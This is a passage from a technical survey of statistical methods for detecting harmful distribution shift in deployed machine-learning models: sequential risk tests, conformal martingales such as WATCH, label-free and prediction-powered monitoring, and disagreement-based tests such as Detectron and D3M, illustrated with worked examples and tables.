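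Shekhar and Ramdas apply the detector to harmful shift by using only an upper bound in the forward direction and a lower bound in the backward direction. An alarm then means that the recent risk is higher than the earlier risk, and improvements don't trigger it. However, they count any rise above the expected training loss as harmful, however small. An operator could add a tolerance by requiring the lower bound to exceed the upper bound by more than ε, with confidence sequences that allow the risk to drift. The detector also needs a new backward sequence for every case, so its computation grows at least quadratically unless the operator updates it less often.

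### Run length or a lifetime guarantee

A detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, but limiting the probability of any false alarm over a detector's lifetime makes it less sensitive to changes that come late in the stream.

The delay in detecting a late change depends on the method. Shekhar and Ramdas also describe a detector that uses only the forward confidence sequence and raises an alarm when the current interval does not overlap an earlier one. The probability that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. After T cases, the interval's width is roughly proportional to 1/√T. If the mean then shifts by Δ, the next s cases move the running average by about sΔ/T. The average therefore leaves the old interval after a number of new cases roughly proportional to √T/Δ, so a stable period 100 times as long makes the delay about ten times as long.

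The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure can do better. *E-detectors* notes that the procedure gives a lifetime guarantee if the gambler's stakes shrink so that they never add up to more than 1. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time of the change. If the stake before case j is 1/(j(j + 1)), for example, the stake placed after 10,000 cases is about 10⁻⁸. It must grow to 20 by itself to trigger an alarm at δ = 5%, which takes about 2,400 cases at an error rate of 20%, by the first-order calculation.

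| Method, limit 15%, new error rate 20% | Promise | Delay after 10,000 good cases | Delay after 365,000 good cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running risk | lifetime probability of 5% | over 10,000 | over 365,000 |
| Restarts with shrinking stakes | lifetime probability of 5% | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Restarts with equal stakes | average run length of 100,000 | 1,270 | 1,270 |

Most of the delay in the first row therefore comes from averaging over the whole stream, rather than from the lifetime guarantee. If a change comes after a good year, an operator who needs that guarantee can still detect it within about four days, provided the null hypothesis limits the error rate on every case. The operator can also run two detectors on the same labels, one with equal stakes to prompt an investigation and one with shrinking stakes to justify withdrawing the model.

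### Conformal test martingales

Vovk and colleagues developed the conformal test martingale, a different kind of detector that tests whether the stream is exchangeable. It scores each case by how badly the model's prediction fits, such as by the distance between the predicted and actual values. For each new case, it computes a p-value, the fraction of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score. It breaks ties at random. If 4 of 99 earlier scores are larger than the new one, the p-value lies between 0.04 and 0.05.

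If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. The successive p-values are also independent. A gambler can therefore bet on each one before seeing it, using a function that averages 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. *WATCH*, by Prinster and colleagues, uses

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If large scores became so common that the p-values were spread between 0 and 0.6, the wealth would typically pass 100 after about 27 cases. By Ville's inequality, an exchangeable stream has at most a 1% chance of ever producing that much wealth.

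The method needs no limit on the risk and no knowledge of the distribution. But like other tests that detect any change, it also raises alarms at benign shifts, and real data streams rarely stay exchangeable for long.

### What WATCH tolerates

*WATCH* changes the null hypothesis to allow some covariate shifts. It weights each earlier score in proportion to its input's current frequency divided by its earlier frequency. If routine cases fall from 80% to 40% of inputs, each routine case gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each difficult case gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the labelling rule is unchanged, the weighted scores have the distribution expected under the new mix of inputs. The p-value is the weighted fraction of scores at least as large as the new one.

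*WATCH* proves that, with the correct weights, the probability of the wealth ever reaching c times its starting value is at most 1/c, and that a Shiryaev-Roberts version has an average run length of at least c. Both results also require each new case to be independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. The first four versions of the paper left out this condition, and the current version gives a three-case counterexample to the original theorem. The covariate shifts that the method targets automatically satisfy the condition.

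The assumption about the weights is harder to satisfy. In practice, a domain classifier estimates them, and *WATCH* leaves guarantees for approximate weights to future work. An alarm can therefore mean that the labelling rule has changed or that the weights are wrong. To save computation, the implementation also compares all new cases with a fixed set of earlier ones once it starts to adapt. P-values that share a fixed set are not exactly independent, so the theorem seems to cover this version only approximately.

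A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it grows large enough, the main martingale begins to adapt. If the main martingale raises an alarm while the second is still low, *WATCH* attributes the alarm to concept shift. If both are large, it attributes the alarm to a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

In one experiment, a model trained on medical spending data received 3,000 test cases, with a benign change to the inputs after the first 500. The standard martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. The weighted martingale raised no alarm and produced narrower intervals. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted martingale raised no alarm under mild or moderate changes in brightness, and raised one only when 70% of the images had the most severe change.

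*WATCH* also measured the detection delay after harmful concept shifts, averaged over 200 repetitions, and compared it with the delays of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. Those methods monitored how often the prediction intervals missed the true value.

| Dataset | *WATCH*, lifetime probability of 1% | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lifetime probability of 1% | *WATCH*, run length of 20,000 | Podkopaev and Ramdas with restarts, run length of 20,000 |
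|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a lifetime guarantee, *WATCH* was three to five times faster. With restarts, the difference nearly disappeared on two of the three datasets, which suggests that dilution is much of the reason the lifetime test is slow. Processing the cases in batches of 50 delayed the restarted tests by another 85 to 96 cases.

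The comparison used a tolerance of zero, and *WATCH* has no setting for a larger one. A change in the labelling rule that makes the model more accurate also violates *WATCH*'s null hypothesis and can trigger an alarm. But with correct weights, the main martingale would accept the harmful fall in the routine share to 40%. The prediction sets would grow to keep containing the correct label often enough, which protects a user who acts on the sets but not an operator who cares about the model's error rate.

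## Monitoring with few labels or none

The risk tests described so far need the correct label for every case they count. Labels are often scarce or late, so several methods try to infer errors from unlabelled cases. This requires assumptions about the missing labels.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Suppose a monitor has a labelled reference sample but sees only inputs after launch. In one possible world, nothing changes. In another, the inputs keep the same distribution, but the new guideline described earlier raises the error rate from 10% to 20%. The monitor's data have exactly the same distribution in both worlds. Its decision depends only on those data, and perhaps on some randomness of its own, so

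P(alarm | new guideline) = P(alarm | no change) ≤ α.

The power of a label-free monitor against pure concept shift therefore cannot exceed its false-positive rate. The same argument applies to a lifetime false-alarm probability. If the guideline changes on the first day, the expected detection delay equals the average run length. Collecting more inputs doesn't help. A second model that guesses the labels doesn't help either, unless it has learned of the new guideline, because its guesses also depend only on the inputs. The limit also applies to the disagreement-based monitor of Nguyen and colleagues.

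The argument extends to shifts that do change the inputs. For any harmful shift, there is a hypothetical shift with the same inputs under which all of the model's predictions are right. That shift is benign because its risk is zero, but a label-free monitor receives the same data under both. If the monitor limits false alarms to 5% under every benign shift, it therefore has at most 5% power against every harmful one. To be useful, a label-free monitor has to exclude some benign shifts by assumption.

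Assuming covariate shift rules out many possibilities, because the labelling rule then stays the same for every kind of input in the reference sample, but it doesn't constrain the labels of new kinds of input. Suppose 20% of a classifier's patients now come from a group that was absent at launch, and its error rate on the others is still 10%. The overall error rate is 9% if the classifier errs on 5% of the new patients, and 20% if it errs on 60% of them. Both rates are consistent with the same inputs and an unchanged labelling rule.

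Ben-David and colleagues proved a related result in 2010 for a learner that has labelled data from one distribution and only unlabelled data from another. Even if the labelling rule is unchanged, the learner is guaranteed to succeed only if the two input distributions are similar and some classifier available to it does well on both. Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that working out a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled data is, in general, as hard as finding the best classifier for those data. Any label-free estimate of accuracy therefore relies on an assumption about the shift, even if its developers don't state one.

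### Predicting the model's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the input alone. This error estimator can be useful even if it is inaccurate. For example, a classifier that does badly on one group of patients may be hard to improve, but the estimator only has to recognize that group.

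Amoukou and colleagues use the loss estimator only to separate high losses from low ones. If its predictions replaced the true losses in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, any bias in them would carry over to the estimated risk. A true loss counts as high if it exceeds a threshold q, and the monitor flags every case whose predicted loss exceeds a second threshold, q̂. To set the thresholds, they try a grid of pairs on labelled reference cases that the estimator did not train on. Among the pairs for which at most 20% of flagged cases have a low true loss, they keep the pair that flags the largest share of high-loss cases.

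After launch, the monitor tracks the proportion of flagged cases. Since some high-loss cases go unflagged,

P(high loss) ≥ P(flagged and high loss) = P(flagged) − P(flagged and low loss).

The monitor can estimate P(flagged) without labels. It can't observe the last term, the share of false flags, so it substitutes the share at launch. This is valid if

(1/t) Σ Pₖ(flagged and low loss) ≤ P₀(flagged and low loss) for every t,

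where Pₖ is the distribution of case k and P₀ the distribution at launch. In words, the average share of false flags since monitoring began must never exceed its launch value.

The monitor computes a confidence sequence for the flagged share and subtracts an upper bound on the share of false flags at launch. This gives a lower bound on the share of high-loss cases in use. The monitor raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the share of high-loss cases at launch by more than the tolerance. Under the condition above, the theorem guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the bounds' error probabilities. An alarm is false if the shift is benign, meaning that the running share of high-loss cases has not risen beyond the tolerance. When the loss only records whether a prediction is right or wrong, that share is the error rate.

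The table applies the method to the classifier, leaving out sampling error. The limit is 150 errors per 1,000 cases.

| Per 1,000 cases | Launch | Harmful covariate shift | Benign shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 64 | 168 | 64 | 64 |
| Flagged but right | 16 | 42 | 146 | 16 |
| Not flagged but wrong | 36 | 31 | 36 | 136 |
| True number of errors | 100 | 199 | 100 | 200 |
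| Monitor's lower bound (flagged minus 16) | 64 | 194 | 194 | 64 |

In the second column, patients of the kind that the estimator flags have become more common, and the monitor rightly raises an alarm. In the third, a new scanner might have made images look unfamiliar without affecting the classifier's accuracy. The monitor counts 210 flags in both cases, so it raises a false alarm in the third. In the last column, the guideline has changed, but the number of flags is not unusual and the monitor raises no alarm.

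### How well the error estimator worked

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and a health survey. They removed part of the training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of one feature, so that the model did badly on such cases. They then gradually added these cases to the stream. The estimators explained less than 30% of the variance in the losses. Even so, the share of flags that were false after the shift almost always stayed below 25%, though it occasionally reached 40%. The monitors flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-loss cases.

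Across these shifts, the detector had a power of 83%, and 11% of its alarms were false. Putting the predicted losses directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test gave a power of 67%, with 41% of alarms false. These figures are not directly comparable, because the experiment counted a shift as harmful for a detector if the same detector with true labels would have raised an alarm. About 41% of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the first detector and 17% for the second, so the first had fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

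In a second experiment, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and ran it on data from the other states and from 2014 to 2018. They judged both detectors by the same standard, counting a shift as harmful if it raised the model's error at all. The new detector caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The direct approach caught 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false.

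The main experiments use a more sensitive variant of the detector in the theorem. The original compares a lower bound that leaves out unflagged errors with a launch rate that includes them. In the table, the bound starts at 64 errors and has to pass 150, so it must rise by more than 86 even though the tolerance is only 50. The variant compares flagged errors in use with flagged errors at launch, so the two start equal. Its guarantee covers only a rise in flagged errors, and it could raise an alarm when unflagged errors have fallen by as much. The original had much lower power and detected none of the house-price shifts, but only 0.4% of its alarms on the census data were false.

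Amoukou and colleagues also compared the variant with Detectron, a method based on disagreement between models, on batches from the health survey. With 3,000 cases, Detectron caught 98% of the harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The variant caught 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false. An operator who would withdraw a model after an alarm might well prefer the variant, despite its lower power.

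The condition on false flags held in only about half of the experiments, but where it failed, the excess was often below 1 percentage point. Amoukou and colleagues regard this as small compared with a false-alarm threshold of 0.2. Comparing it with the tolerance is more relevant, because the excess raises the lower bound by the same amount. An excess of 1 point reduces a 5-point tolerance to about 4, and could by itself cause a false alarm when the tolerance is zero. Subtracting a large enough allowance for the excess restores the guarantee, but the operator has to guess how large, because measuring the excess takes labels.

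### Monitoring a model that adapts

Some deployed models use test-time adaptation, updating their own parameters on each batch of unlabelled inputs, for instance to make their predictions more confident. This can preserve accuracy under a shift, but it can also ruin the model. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend label-free monitoring to such models by comparing the running risk of the successive versions with the launch risk of the original.

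The monitor flags a case when the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold, so it requires no second model. After each model update, the monitor runs the new version on the labelled reference sample and chooses the threshold again, because adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

Their condition on false flags is weaker. For right-or-wrong errors, it is

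average false flags in use ≤ false flags at launch + average missed errors in use.

The harmful covariate shift in the table produces 42 false flags, up from 16 at launch, so it breaks the earlier condition. The new condition holds, because 42 is less than 16 + 31 = 47. The lower bound of 194 errors is also correct, since the true number is 199. The benign shift breaks both conditions, because its 146 false flags are more than 16 + 36 = 52.

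The true error rate equals the flagged share, minus false flags, plus missed errors. When each prediction is either right or wrong, the new condition is therefore equivalent to the lower bound being correct. No weaker condition would suffice, but assuming this one gives no independent reason to trust the bound. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition requires labelled cases from the stream. If the condition holds, the lifetime guarantee follows as before. For graded losses, the method uses τ × P(loss > τ), for some threshold τ, as a lower bound on the risk, which makes the method less sensitive.

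The experiments used 1,000 reference labels, a tolerance of 5 points, and a permitted lifetime false-alarm probability of 20%. Under the heaviest noise on ImageNet photographs, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on unchanged photographs or on satellite images where error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed to predicting a single class, even though the monitor relied on that model's own confidence.

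The evidence is weaker for a model that stays fixed. Under the heaviest noise, the fixed model violated the condition throughout the stream. The alarm was still correct because the shift was harmful, but the theorem did not justify it. Uncertainty also failed as a signal for methods that adapt only a model's last layer, so Schirmer and colleagues used the distance from each input to the nearest class prototype instead.

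They report that the condition of Amoukou and colleagues failed in nearly all of these settings, and that the earlier method raised a false alarm on unchanged photographs. But they ran that method with the model's uncertainty instead of a trained error estimator, so they did not fully test it.

### Correcting synthetic labels with a few true ones

A few true labels can remove the need for assumptions about false flags. Prediction-powered risk monitoring (Zhang and colleagues) uses a labelling model to assign synthetic labels to many cases, and uses true labels to measure the error in the resulting risk estimate. The labelling model may be a larger model, a language model acting as a judge, or the deployed model itself.

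In each round, the operator has n cases with true labels and N without. Write ℓ for the loss against the true label and ℓ̃ for the loss against the synthetic one. The risk estimate is

R̂ = η × (mean of ℓ̃ over the N unlabelled cases) + (mean of ℓ − ηℓ̃ over the n labelled cases),

where η sets how much the estimate relies on synthetic labels. Suppose η = 1, and that by the synthetic labels the classifier errs on 14% of the unlabelled cases. On 50 cases with true labels, it makes 10 errors by the true labels and 8 by the synthetic ones. The synthetic labels thus understate its error rate by 4 points on these cases, and the corrected estimate is 14% + 20% − 16% = 18%.

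If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, this estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the synthetic labels are, because ηℓ̃ has the same expected value in both groups and its two appearances cancel on average. The operator must choose η using only data from earlier rounds, since a choice based on the current cases could introduce bias.

The monitor rescales the estimates to between 0 and 1 and uses them in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with Howard and colleagues' confidence sequence as the lower bound. It corrects the estimate of the launch risk in the same way. The theorem gives the same limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability, δ_S + δ_T.

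Zhang and colleagues call this guarantee assumption-free because it holds for any labelling model and any shift, but the cases must be independent and the ones that get true labels must be chosen at random. If doctors label only the patients they worry about, the correction measures the labelling model's bias on those patients rather than on all patients.

The method can detect concept shift only through the true labels. If the labelling model follows the old guideline, the synthetic errors stay the same when the guideline changes, so all the evidence has to come from the n labelled cases.

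### How many labels the correction saves

Let σ² be the variance of the true loss and ρ its correlation with the synthetic loss. With the best η, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

With true labels alone, the variance would be σ²/n. If ρ = 0.8 and unlabelled cases are so plentiful that n/N is close to zero, the variance falls by 0.8², or 64%. An estimate from 100 true labels is then as precise as one from about 280 true labels without synthetic ones. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one, the variance falls by 60%, and with equal numbers of each, it falls by only 32%.

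A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach. If the classifier's error rate is 20%, whether measured with the true labels or the synthetic ones, the synthetic labels must reveal 84% of its actual errors. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by at most 25%.

These figures overstate how much sooner the alarm comes, because the corrected estimate can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η. To fit this range between 0 and 1, the monitor has to divide by 1 + 2η, which shrinks the gap between the risk and the limit by the same factor. The rescaling has to cover the largest η the operator permits, so the gap shrinks by the full factor even when the monitor currently relies little on synthetic labels.

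Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the delay when the error rate is above the limit from the start. The table applies this formula to an error rate that rises to 20%, with a fixed limit of 15%, δ_T = 5%, ρ = 0.8 and 15 unlabelled cases per label. Each entry uses the best constant value of λ in the confidence sequence.

| True labels per round | Labels needed with true labels only | Labels needed with correction, ignoring rescaling | Labels needed with correction |
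|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 230 | 340 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 830 | 1,800 |

With one label per round, the correction reduces the number of labels needed by about a quarter. At 20 true labels a day, the alarm comes after 17 days instead of 23, which prevents about 600 errors at 1,000 cases a day. With ten labels per round, the correction makes detection slower, because averaging ten cases already removes most of the variance and the minimum margin set by the range of the estimate matters more. An operator who receives labels in batches should therefore treat each labelled case, together with its own group of unlabelled cases, as a separate round.

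### Results for images, language models and radio signals

In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a favourable arrangement of one true label and 15 synthetic ones per round. In the first experiment, a small network classified CIFAR-10 photographs under gradually increasing noise, and a much deeper network supplied the synthetic labels. The running risk passed the limit at round 600. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about round 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about round 800. A label-free monitor based on the method of Schirmer and colleagues never raised an alarm.

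The deployed network could also label its own cases, which gave alarms at about 760 and 790. This works only with a graded loss, here the Brier score. A synthetic loss that only recorded right or wrong would always be zero, because the network would always agree with its own label.

In the second experiment, a small language model answered questions from several sets, including medical ones, and the questions became harder from round 200. The running risk passed the limit at round 280. The corrected monitor raised an alarm at about round 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Alarms came earlier with better labelling models. With η adjusted to the last 60 rounds, the alarm came on average at round 509 with the weakest labelling model and at round 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Fixing η at 1 delayed these alarms by 19 and 11 rounds, respectively. In repeated runs without a harmful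 shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

The telecommunications experiment monitored a neural network that decodes a phone's signals at a base station with 16 antennas. The station estimates the statistics of the radio channel only once, so the estimate goes out of date as the phone moves. Phones already transmit known symbols, called pilots, which serve as true labels with little added overhead. Each round used one pilot and 32 ordinary symbols, and the network labelled its own output. The corrected monitor again raised an alarm earlier on average.

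For the image and language tasks, these gains are modest unless the labelling model is very good, at 30 to 40 rounds out of delays of 190 to 250. All three experiments test the running risk, so a long period of good performance would still delay the alarm. Csillag and colleagues avoid this problem by applying prediction-powered methods to change detection.

### Choosing which cases to label

The operator can also use fewer labels by choosing when to request them. *MLDemon* (2021) estimates a model's current performance from unlabelled data and a small number of labels that it requests from experts, within a budget. It assumes that the data can drift only by a limited amount from one step to the next, so an old estimate remains useful for a while.

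Suppose a classifier's error rate can move by at most 1 point per 10,000 cases, and the operator wants to know it to within 5 points. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,950 random labels give an estimate within 2.5 points with 95% confidence. The error rate then takes at least 25,000 cases to drift by another 2.5 points, so the operator has to label about 12% of all cases, ignoring drift within each batch. A margin of 10 points requires labeling only 1.5%, because each batch needs a quarter of the labels and lasts twice as long. In general, the share of cases to label is proportional to the maximum speed of drift and inversely proportional to the cube of the margin. The calculation doesn't hold if the error rate can jump, as when a guideline changes overnight.

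Later methods choose individual cases. Zrnic and Candès call their version active statistical inference. The operator labels case i with a known probability πᵢ, which is higher when a model is unsure about the loss. If gᵢ is the predicted loss, the estimate for the case is gᵢ when the operator doesn't label it and

gᵢ + (ℓᵢ − gᵢ)/πᵢ

when the operator does. Dividing by πᵢ makes up for similar cases that went unlabelled, so the estimate is unbiased. This requires every πᵢ to be positive and known, unlike in streams where the model's own decisions determine which labels appear.

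How much this saves depends on how well the operator can locate the errors. If the classifier errs on 5% of routine cases and 30% of difficult ones, and the operator can tell the two kinds apart, the best division of 100 labels gives about 34 to difficult cases, instead of the 20 they would get on average under random sampling. This reduces the variance of the estimated error rate by only 21%. The saving can be much larger for rare failures. If the operator can identify a group making up 1% of cases, half of which fail, while only 0.1% of other cases fail, giving that group 14% of the labels reduces the variance by 78%.

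Very small labelling probabilities are risky in a continuous monitor. An unexpected error on a case with πᵢ = 1% counts as about 100 errors, and a confidence sequence must allow for the wide range of values this creates, as it does with corrected synthetic labels. Setting a minimum labelling probability of, say, one fifth of the average limits the range but loses some precision.

### When labels arrive late

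If every label arrives after the same delay, the operator can run an ordinary labelled monitor on the cases in their original order. The false-alarm guarantee doesn't change, but each alarm is delayed by the same amount as the labels.

Labels that arrive at different times can bias the monitor. Suppose the model that predicts death within 14 days handles 1,000 new patients a day, and 100 of them die within that time. It misses 60 of these deaths and wrongly predicts death for 40 survivors, so its error rate is 10%. But a patient who dies has a final label at once, while a survivor has none for 14 days. In the first two weeks, all the available labels are deaths, and the model's error rate on them is 60%. A monitor that counted labels as they arrived would raise a false alarm. It should instead count the patients admitted on a given day together, once they all have final labels.

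Zhang and colleagues also consider labels that arrive only every k-th round. Their lower bound on the running risk uses corrected estimates for the labelled rounds and the label-free bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the others. In an image experiment, this combined bound raised an alarm earlier than a monitor that updated only in labelled rounds. However, the combined bound's guarantee again depends on the condition about false flags, because most rounds have no labels.

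The combination can also hide a concept shift. In the concept shift in the table, the true error rate is 20% and the label-free bound is 6.4%. If one day in seven has labels, the combined bound can't exceed

(1/7) × 20% + (6/7) × 6.4% ≈ 8.3%,

so the monitor will never raise an alarm at the 15% limit. A test on the labelled days alone would eventually detect the shift. If the operator chooses those days at random, they represent the other days too, and there seems little reason to fill the gaps with a label-free bound.

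### Comparing the methods

All of the methods in the table assume independent cases or limited drift, in addition to the assumptions it lists.

| Method | Labels after launch | Further assumption | Guarantee | Can it detect pure concept shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | every case, or a random sample | none | lifetime limit on false alarms about the running risk | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | a few random cases per round | none about the synthetic labels | the same | yes, through the true labels |
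| Schirmer and colleagues | none | any rise in false flags is no larger than the share of missed errors | the same | no |
| Amoukou and colleagues, original test | none | false flags do not become more common | lifetime limit on false alarms about the share of high-loss cases | no |
| *MLDemon* | on request | the data drift slowly | accuracy of the estimated performance, rather than a limit on false alarms | yes, once it requests labels |

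Labeling a few randomly chosen cases each day seems more useful than any label-free guarantee. With 20 labels a day, an operator can detect a doubling of the error rate in about three weeks, whatever caused it. When labels take months to arrive, as with loan defaults, a label-free monitor may be the only early warning. Its alarms are better grounds for ordering an expert review than for withdrawing the model.

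## Monitoring by disagreement between models

Developers can also monitor a deployed model without labels by comparing it with other models that fit the training data about equally well. Suppose a developer trains two models on patients under 50, and both flag any blood-pressure reading above 140. For an 85-year-old, one model might keep that threshold while the other raises it to 160. The models make the same errors on the training data but disagree about 85-year-olds with readings between 140 and 160. At least one of them must be wrong about each such patient, and the training data don't show which. As more of these patients arrive, the deployed model's error rate at launch becomes a less reliable estimate of its current error rate.

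### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced Detectron, which trains new models to disagree with the deployed one. Each new model is trained to label the original training data correctly and, with lower priority, to disagree with the deployed model on a batch of m unlabelled new cases. Each new case has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than labelling one more training case correctly. Up to five models are trained in turn, each using only the new cases on which all earlier ones agreed with the deployed model. The test statistic is the fraction of new cases on which at least one new model disagrees with the deployed one.

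A flexible model can memorize individual cases and so contradict some predictions even on unchanged data. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on 100 held-out batches of the same size, and raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new batch is higher than on 95% of the held-out batches. A second version applies a KS test to the entropies of the new and held-out cases, where entropy measures how evenly the models together spread their probability over the classes.

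The new models tend to disagree with the classifier on cases it gets wrong. When Ginsberg and colleagues removed the photographs on which they disagreed, the classifier's accuracy on the rest rose. But their theorem shows only that extra disagreement implies a change in the inputs, and it covers a simpler procedure that trains and tests on separate new cases. The 5% false-positive rate also doesn't extend to harmless shifts, because the calibration uses unchanged data. In the comparison by Amoukou and colleagues described earlier, 60% of Detectron's alarms were false.

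The result also depends on which kinds of models are allowed to disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with two classes separated by a quadratic curve. Straight-line classifiers that fit the training data cannot disagree, so the test has no power. Quadratic classifiers disagree about inputs far from the training data, and more flexible ones disagree about nearby inputs too. The test therefore flags more shifts as harmful when it uses more flexible models. Detectron also quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities received photographs of people with darker skin. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that such alarms could prevent a model from being used for people it might have served well.

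Detectron is attractive mainly because it can work with very small batches. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses it for this reason and because it needs little tuning.

### A bound on the error from disagreement

Disagreement can also provide an upper bound on the model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, define the disagreement discrepancy between the deployed model f and another model h as

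Δ(f, h) = Q(f ≠ h) − P(f ≠ h).

Here P(f ≠ h) and Q(f ≠ h) are the probabilities that f and h disagree on an input at launch and in use. If h is the correct labelling rule g, every disagreement is an error by f, so Δ(f, g) is the rise in f's error rate. An operator without labels can't calculate Δ(f, g), but can train a critic, a model that agrees with f as often as possible on reference inputs and disagrees as often as possible on new ones.

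If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as Δ(f, g), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate in use is at most

R̂₀ + Δ̂ + √((n₀ + 4m) ln(1/δ)/(2n₀m)),

where R̂₀ is the observed error rate on n₀ reference cases, Δ̂ is the critic's observed discrepancy and m is the number of new cases. These cases must be separate from the ones that trained the critic. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of 10,000 reference cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of those and on 9% of 1,000 new cases. With δ = 5%, the last term is 4.6 points, and the bound is 10% + 7% + 4.6% = 21.6%.

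The condition is plausible because the critic is trained to maximize its discrepancy, while nobody chose the correct labels to contradict f. It is still a strong assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error.

In tests with δ = 1% on 11 collections of images, the bound held for 98.9% of shifts when the critics used the model's output scores. Four earlier methods of estimating error without labels gave a value at least as high as the true error for only 12% to 30% of shifts. The bound's success rate fell to 75% for models with domain-adversarial training, which makes the internal features of reference and new inputs hard to tell apart. A critic with a large discrepancy would tell them apart, so this training makes such critics harder to find.

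On average, the bound differed from the true error by 15 points, and it was nearly always too high. It would therefore often exceed an operator's 15% limit even if the true error had stayed at 10%. This makes a high upper bound weak evidence of harm, though a low one can be a reason to keep using a model. An alarm needs a lower bound on the error, as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

### D3M step by step

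Nguyen and colleagues presented Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) at NeurIPS in 2025. D3M samples alternative predictions from the deployed model itself, so unlike Detectron, it doesn't have to keep the training data or train new models for every batch.

The developers train a neural network with a Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer gives a normal distribution over each class's score instead of a single score. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability under these distributions.

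To calibrate, the monitor draws a batch of m unlabelled inputs, with replacement, from a held-out sample. For each input, it draws a set of scores, converts them to probabilities and uses these to draw a label. It labels the whole batch this way 5,000 times, and each time calculates the fraction of labels that differ from the model's predictions. It stores the largest of these fractions, the batch's maximum disagreement rate. It repeats this procedure for 1,000 batches.

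During deployment, the monitor calculates the maximum disagreement rate for m new inputs in the same way. It raises an alarm if this rate reaches the (1 − α) quantile of the stored rates. With α = 5%, the new rate has to be at least as high as about 95% of them.

Once deployed, D3M needs only the model and the stored rates, so it could run on a hospital device without access to the patient records used for training. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, preparing D3M for deployment took less than an hour, not counting the search for good settings. However, the model must have a Bayesian last layer, and they note that D3M does not yet work for classifiers that consist of a prompt to a language model.

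D3M also draws the label for each patient independently, whereas a real alternative model might be wrong about a whole group of patients at once. If each of 200 sampled labels has a 10% chance of differing from the deployed model's prediction, the largest number of differences in 5,000 draws of the 200 labels is usually about 37. If the chance rises to 15%, the largest number is usually about 50. In practice, therefore, D3M seems close to a test for a rise in the model's average uncertainty.

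### Guarantees for the idealised version

The theorems cover an idealised D3M that searches all suitable models for the one that disagrees most with f. They assume two classes, independent cases and pure covariate shift. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | the class of available models, including f and the correct rule g |
| ε_f | the error rate of f at launch |
| H_p | the models in H with a launch error rate of at most ε_f |
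| ε_p, ε_q | the highest rate of disagreement with f by any model in H_p, at launch and in use |
| ξ | the largest rise in disagreement with f for any single model in H_p |
| d, d_p | the VC dimensions of H and H_p |
| n, m | the number of labelled training cases and of unlabelled cases in use |
| α, β | the chosen false-positive rate and the permitted probability of a miss |
| ε₀ | the margin by which an alternative model's training error must lie below ε_f |

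The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3.

In these theorems, a shift is deteriorating if ξ > 0, meaning that at least one model in H_p disagrees with f more often than before. If ξ = 0, the claimed false-positive rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(d − nε₀²)),

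regardless of m. The O means that the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. If ξ > 0 and ε_q > ε_p, the power is at least

(1 − β) × (1 − O(exp(d − nε₀²))),

provided that m is of order

((1 + √r)/(ξ − 2ε_f))² × (d_p + ln(1/β)), where r = (d_p + ln(1/α))/(d_p + ln(1/β)).

For fixed r, m therefore grows in proportion to (d_p + ln(1/β))/(ξ − 2ε_f)². The term 2ε_f arises because two models that each err on at most a fraction ε_f of cases can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε_f of them, so ε_p ≤ 2ε_f. In deployment, the model with the largest rise disagrees with f on at least a fraction ξ of cases, so the maximum disagreement rises by at least ξ − 2ε_f.

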